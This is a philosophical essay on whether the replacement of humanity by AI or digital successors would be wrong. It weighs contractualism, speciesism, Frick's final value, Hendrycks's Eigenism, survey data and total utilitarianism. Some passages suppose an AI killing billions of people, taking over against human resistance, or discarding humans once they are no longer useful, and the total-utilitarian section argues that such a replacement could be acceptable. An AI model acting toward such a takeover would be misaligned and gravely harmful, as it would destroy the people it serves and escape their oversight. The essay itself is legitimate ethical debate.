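*How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) uses a thought experiment that Torres published in 2023. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion. A catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. Kellis and Torres ask whether the catastrophe in World B is worse.

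Going extinct is a process, and being extinct is the state that follows. Suppose two catastrophes do equal harm to the people alive at the time, but only the second ends humanity. On an equivalence view, only the process matters, so the two are equally bad, and someone who caused both would have done nothing extra wrong in the second case. This view also implies that if everyone freely decided not to have children, the resulting extinction would not be wrong, because nobody would be left to suffer from it. On a further-loss view, the second catastrophe is much worse because it also rules out all the happiness, art and science that could have followed. Total utilitarianism is a further-loss view, while person-affecting views lead to equivalence.

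Kellis and Torres lean towards equivalence. They think a long future for humanity would be good if people's lives were worthwhile, but they are not convinced that being extinct would be bad in itself. They want to prevent extinction because it would probably be violent and involuntary.

For simplicity, they consider only extinction that leaves no successors. We can add a World C, where the same 10 billion people die but a flourishing machine civilisation survives them. On an equivalence view, this is as bad as the other two catastrophes. A total utilitarian would think it far better than World B, and possibly better than World A, since the machines could have the happiness that future humans would have had. Someone who thinks only humans can carry on certain valuable things would put World C closer to World B. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025)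 applies the same categories to a misaligned superintelligence and calls the question "deceptively complex".

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The deaths may therefore not be all that makes extinction bad. The main difference is that, without extinction, other people will survive those who die. Defenders of human continuation have to explain why that matters and why the survivors could not be machines.

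### Complaints from the living

Some philosophers think that whether humanity continues matters only through its effects on people who exist. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and each objection must come from an individual whom the principle would burden. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) uses this theory to assess four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer or die, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two, because people who never exist have no complaint, and the end of civilisation, apart from its effects on people, burdens nobody in particular.

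This gives a contractualist a very strong objection to an AI that kills people, and an objection to frightening people with that prospect. It also undermines Derek Shiller's argument for replacing humans with happy artificial minds, because minds that are never built can have no complaint about it. If they were built, though, they would have complaints of their own, for example against anyone who wanted to delete them.

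The theory gives much weaker grounds for objecting to a pleasant decline. If people found AI companions so agreeable that they stopped having children, and the last generation didn't mind, nobody would have a complaint, even though civilisation would have ended largely through inattention. Readers who find this troubling will think Finneron-Burns was wrong to exclude the loss of civilisation. Kellis and Torres would presumably accept the result.

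Most people would want a say in whether humanity continues. Dan Hendrycks argues in an AI Frontiers essay that it would be "profoundly undemocratic" to let a worldview that most of the public rejects guide AI development. An undated Public First poll found that only 23% of Americans thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea. The poll also found that 44% had not known that leading laboratories were trying to create it, so they can hardly have agreed to it.

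Consent matters even more for replacing humanity than for an ordinary gamble on superintelligence. Bostrom compares that gamble to surgery, which might at least let the patient live longer. People replaced by machines get no comparable benefit, so a developer can't claim to be acting in their interest. Torres, in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, observes that most of the pessimists and radical environmentalists who want humanity to die out insist that extinction be voluntary. Accelerationism, by contrast, is compatible with a takeover that people resist.

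However, the argument from consent addresses only who may decide, so it would give no reason to oppose replacement if a successionist persuaded everybody. It does rule out a decision by a few developers, and probably any decision that forces people to die or go childless. If 60% of the world voted for replacement, more than three billion people would still be against it, and a majority has no right to vote away a minority's lives. Later humans and future digital minds would have no vote.

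### Loyalty to our own kind

Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital beings. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended that preference in his essay "The Human Prejudice". In his summary on the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* page, he says that comparing it to racism and sexism rests on a misconception, which involves trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

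Bernard Williams argued that things matter to somebody, and the universe is not somebody. A critic who asks whether humans are really more important than other beings seems to want an answer from no one's point of view. Williams thought no such answer exists, but that humans can still be especially important to humans. He imagined aliens arriving on Earth with their own plans for us. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes the one question he thought would then remain: "Which side are you on?" He also warned that "hopes for self-improvement can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred". This seems relevant to Richard Sutton, who is open to AI succeeding humanity partly because he thinks humanity's record is poor.

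*Why I am not a successionist* makes a similar argument. It accepts that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. But its author still prefers humans to AIs, in the same way that he prefers his own family to strangers with similar traits.

The obvious reply is that a racist could also ask which side we are on. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, reports similar objections from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who thinks Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and ignores how arbitrary it is to care about species membership. A university teaching outline, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, adds that critics of speciesism don't need to take the universe's point of view either. People who side with animals or machines are also judging as humans, so we still have to decide which group loyalties are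 acceptable.

One way to assess loyalty to humans is to look at what it would permit. A parent may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, but may not take a stranger's kidney for their child. Loyalty to humans could similarly allow us to refuse to let machines replace us, but not to torture them. It is less clear whether this loyalty would allow eight billion people to keep a whole galaxy for themselves when digital minds could use most of it.

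Savulescu also objects that Williams depends on internalism, a disputed theory on which people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. This is a serious weakness here because, if Page simply cares more about digital life than about humans, Williams can say only that Page has joined the other side, not that he has made a mistake about the universe.

### Projects that need people after us

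The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that we depend on future people more than we realise. In his doomsday scenario, you will live a full life, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. You lose nothing personally, yet Scheffler expects that many of your activities would come to seem pointless, especially those aimed at a distant result, such as cancer research. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes his conclusion that "the survival of humanity matters to us more" than we tend to suppose, and in one sense more than our own survival. If he is right, the prospect of having no successors would damage living people's lives, so even Finneron-Burns could count some of the harm.

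Machines, however, might be able to take over many of these projects. An astronomer who wants someone to find out what dark matter is could be content for an AI to do it. But a cure for Alzheimer's disease is useless if nobody has a human brain, and a cuisine needs people to eat it. Religions and local traditions might need beings very much like us. Scheffler's argument therefore gives us reason to want humans to continue only to the extent that our projects require them. The argument could also weaken over time if people came to regard AIs as their heirs.

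Another difficulty is that everyone already knows humanity will end at some point, and few people find their work pointless because of it. The doomsday scenario disturbs us because the end comes so soon. In a paper for the Journal of Moral Philosophy, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Such reasons concern only the near future. But if every generation has projects that need another generation, there will always be reasons of this kind to continue.

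### Humanity as something worth preserving

Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons to ensure that humanity survives. One is that, other things being equal, we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake), and the right response to something with final value is to sustain it. Sustaining humanity does not require maximising the number of people, just as people who want to save tigers are not usually trying to produce as many tigers as possible.

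The second reason avoids a difficulty with the first. Many people think that creating another happy person is neither good nor bad in itself. The philosopher John Broome objects that this neutrality is "greedy" because it can cancel out harm. A change that harms existing people can seem neutral overall if it also creates new people. Whether or not Broome is right, a person who values humanity itself can oppose extinction without claiming that every extra birth improves the world.

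Final value also gives us a reason not to replace a valuable thing with something better. Mogensen groups Frick with G. A. Cohen, who thought we should conserve valuable things that already exist. For example, a museum would not normally burn a Rembrandt to make room for a slightly better painting. If humanity is valuable in this way, a successor's greater happiness doesn't automatically justify replacing it.

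The hardest question for this view is what would count as humanity's survival. The essay *‘Humanity’* notes that Frick raises this question at the end of his paper but gives no positive answer. The essay suggests that by "humanity" people mean something more like a corporate entity than the collection of humans now living. A company can survive after all its original staff have left. If humanity can also outlast its current members, perhaps its later members could be machines.

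Torres thinks that transhumanists and longtermists exploit this ambiguity by counting our posthuman descendants as part of humanity, and quotes Toby Ord's statement that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy". But Ord's remark could describe people who choose to improve themselves over many generations. People can preserve something valuable while letting it change. A language, for example, can survive for a thousand years even though its first speakers would no longer understand it.

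Uploading raises the same problem for individuals. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) argues that a copy of your mind would not be you. Somebody could copy the upload and run one version in France and another in China, and you can't be in two places at once. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a technologically sophisticated "form of suicide". If he is right, uploading everyone would kill eight billion people, whatever the uploads did afterwards. Derek Parfit would have questioned the importance of this conclusion, since he thought what matters in survival comes in degrees and does not require strict identity.

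Frick's view also leaves open how much humanity's final value should count against the wellbeing of trillions of machines. It might require only that enough humans survive to keep their cultures going, which would rule out complete replacement but still allow machines to have nearly everything.

### Caring in proportion to connection

Hendrycks has developed an ethical theory partly to avoid the conclusion that machines should replace us. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, starts from Parfit's idea that identity comes in degrees. He thinks of a self as a pattern of information, made up of memories, values and relationships, and parts of that pattern exist in other people. A husband may remember years of private history that nobody else shares with his wife. An agent with pattern *u* should try to maximise

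*S* = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*),

where *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of individual *i* and *c*(*i*) is how much of the agent's pattern that individual carries. If *c* is 1 for the agent and 0 for everybody else, the result is egoism. If it is the same for every sentient being, the result is utilitarianism.

Hendrycks measures connection with a method from game theory that divides the credit for each piece of information equally among everyone who has it. Suppose a woman's pattern has ten equally large pieces. Six are hers alone, she shares three with her husband, and the last is a language the couple share with a billion other people. Her own weight is then about 0.75, her husband's is about 0.15, and each other speaker's is about one ten-billionth.

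He estimates the weights for a typical person as follows:

| Individual | Weight of each | Weight of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Only child | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Close AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| 7.8 billion foreign strangers | 0.00000000000063 | 0.0049 |

These estimates led to the best-known objection to the theory. A participant in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* pointed out that the dog has about three quarters of the weight of all foreign strangers combined. On Hendrycks's figures, a benefit to the dog counts as much as an equal benefit to each of about six billion people. Matthew Adelstein, in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, complains that one person's enjoyment of a meal would matter more than feeding everyone in India. His claim follows from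 the table, which gives the person's meal more than 600 times the weight of equally good meals for all of India.

Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative and says they depend on informed guesses. He adds that people have further reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone benefits from a society that condemns cruelty. He also wants public officials to use the pattern of their whole community, which would keep a mayor from favouring their own dog. These replies help, but the guesses would have to give strangers vastly more weight to produce anything like ordinary morality.

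Adelstein also objects that parents should help their children for the children's sake, not because the children resemble them. Another of his objections is that, under the view he criticises, identical copies divide the credit between them, so creating a million copies of a man who is being tortured would hardly make things worse. This objection is especially relevant to digital minds, which are easy to copy.

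The division of credit is also supposed to protect humanity. Suppose a community adds an enormous number of AIs that share only generic information with it, such as its language, and that this information makes up 1% of the community's pattern. If the existing members have a wellbeing of 100 each and the AIs have 1 each, the community's total falls from 100 to about 99, however many AIs there are. Under total utilitarianism, the total would instead rise with every AI. Hendrycks concludes that great numbers of barely happy AIs could never justify replacing humanity.

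Eigenism limits how much successors can add to the total through their numbers, but not how much they can add by being happier. If machines replaced humans completely and carried 1% of the old pattern, the new total would be 1% of the machines' average wellbeing. That exceeds the old total once they are more than 100 times as happy as humans, and Hendrycks imagines an AI whose pleasures are thousands of times more intense than ours. The 1% is an invented figure, and with a much smaller overlap, replacement would lower the total. But an AI that has learned from most of what humans have written might share a good deal more with us than an alien would.

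### How people judge extinction

Most of these theories rely on philosophers' own reactions to imaginary cases. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested other people's reactions in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who choose the second difference regard extinction as uniquely bad, because they think losing the last fifth of humanity is worse than losing the first four fifths.

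Different groups saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the last, survivors would go on to have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among people who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

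| Version | British public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

Without prompting, most people think mainly about the deaths extinction would cause. The sterilisation version of the question removes those deaths, and twice as many British participants found extinction uniquely bad in that version as in the plain one. The increase in the US was too small to rule out chance. The promise of a very good future had the largest effect. Among people who named existential risk as their most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad even without this promise, though only 28 of them answered the plain question.

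Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). In both countries, between 66% and 70% said that human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. Participants gave three main reasons why it would be bad: all human progress would be lost, humanity would have failed in a duty to protect future generations, and people would die in pain. A painless replacement by machines would remove the third reason, and machines that preserved human science and art might remove much of the first. The duty to future generations would remain, unless people came to count machines among them.

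Neither study asked about machine successors. The survivors in the very good future were human, and participants who saw that version read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Its effect suggests that people care about how well things go after us, but it may not support successionism. Researchers could add a version in which everyone dies but happy AIs preserve human culture for a billion years. If most people still found that outcome uniquely bad, they would be valuing humans in particular, whereas a much smaller share would suggest that people care more about a good future than about who lives in it.

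### Whether humans and machines could coexist

Coexistence would avoid all three wrongs, because nobody would have to die, later humans could be born, and people could keep the activities that need humans. Torres doubts that coexistence would last, because posthumans would have little reason to keep us. Some transhumanists speak of "legacy humans", whom posthumans might keep in pens or as pets, but Torres writes in the Truthdig essay that we would more likely disappear. Torres therefore opposes any posthuman species that would replace or marginalise ours within the next few centuries or millennia.

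Hendrycks is more hopeful, and compares humans and AIs to coral and the algae that live inside it, where each provides something the other needs. If an AI shared years of private history with a particular person, losing that person would mean losing part of itself. An attack on humanity would then threaten many AIs, which might act together to stop it. AIs would also have selfish reasons to protect older and weaker minds, because every model eventually becomes obsolete. An AI that discarded humans once they were no longer useful would teach its successors to discard it too.

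Hendrycks's own formula reveals a problem with this plan. An AI could store copies of its complete history with a person. The formula would then divide the credit for each shared memory among more holders, so the person would carry less of the AI's pattern and matter less to it. Hendrycks wants AIs to keep such histories private so that they stay unique, but an AI trying to preserve its memories would have good reason to back them up.

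The appeal to obsolescence is stronger, since it doesn't require AIs to be fond of anyone. But a sufficiently powerful AI might expect never to be replaced, or might design successors that were certain to be loyal to it. Torres's pessimism may also be wrong, because developers have at least some influence over what AIs value, which chimpanzees never had over humans. Whether coexistence lasts probably depends on how well developers use that influence before AIs become more powerful than humans.

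### What a total utilitarian can accept

A total utilitarian would agree that killing living people is very bad, but would hold that the value of a flourishing machine civilisation outweighs the deaths. If an AI killed eight billion people who had an average of 40 years left, the world would lose 320 billion years of life. By Bostrom's estimates, digital minds around a single star could live that many years in about a millionth of a second.

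For a total utilitarian, most of the other reasons carry no weight of their own. The absence of humans is no loss if equally happy machines take their place. Williams's loyalty and Hendrycks's weights conflict with impartiality, and Frick's final value is not a kind of wellbeing. A total utilitarian could count the distress that Scheffler predicts, but that distress would end with the last generation. Consent would matter only for its effects, for example because people would fight a takeover they had not agreed to.

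Uncertainty about the machines' welfare is a much stronger reason. *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 experts from early 2025, found that the median respondent put the chance that computers could have subjective experiences at 90%, though the survey may have attracted people who already took digital minds seriously. Its respondents disagreed about whether the welfare of such minds would be positive or negative overall. If the machines mostly suffered, a total utilitarian would have to consider a universe full of them worse than an empty one.

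Humans could serve as insurance in case the machines turned out to feel nothing. Suppose humans kept 0.01% of all resources, the share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, and machines had the rest. If the machines felt nothing, the surviving humans might still be able to regain control of the future. Reserving their share gives up at most a ten-thousandth of the value of the best outcome, so it is worthwhile if the chance of such a rescue is greater than one in 10,000. The humans would need enough power to carry out the rescue, so a total utilitarian has a reason to want them to keep more than a comfortable place to live.

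Human continuation becomes less valuable as insurance when the danger falls. Handfield expects impartial reasons eventually to favour hastening the end of our species, even if they now favour prolonging its survival. Under total utilitarianism, anyone sure enough that the machines were happy and would stay happy should give them the last ten-thousandth too. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to value something besides total wellbeing.
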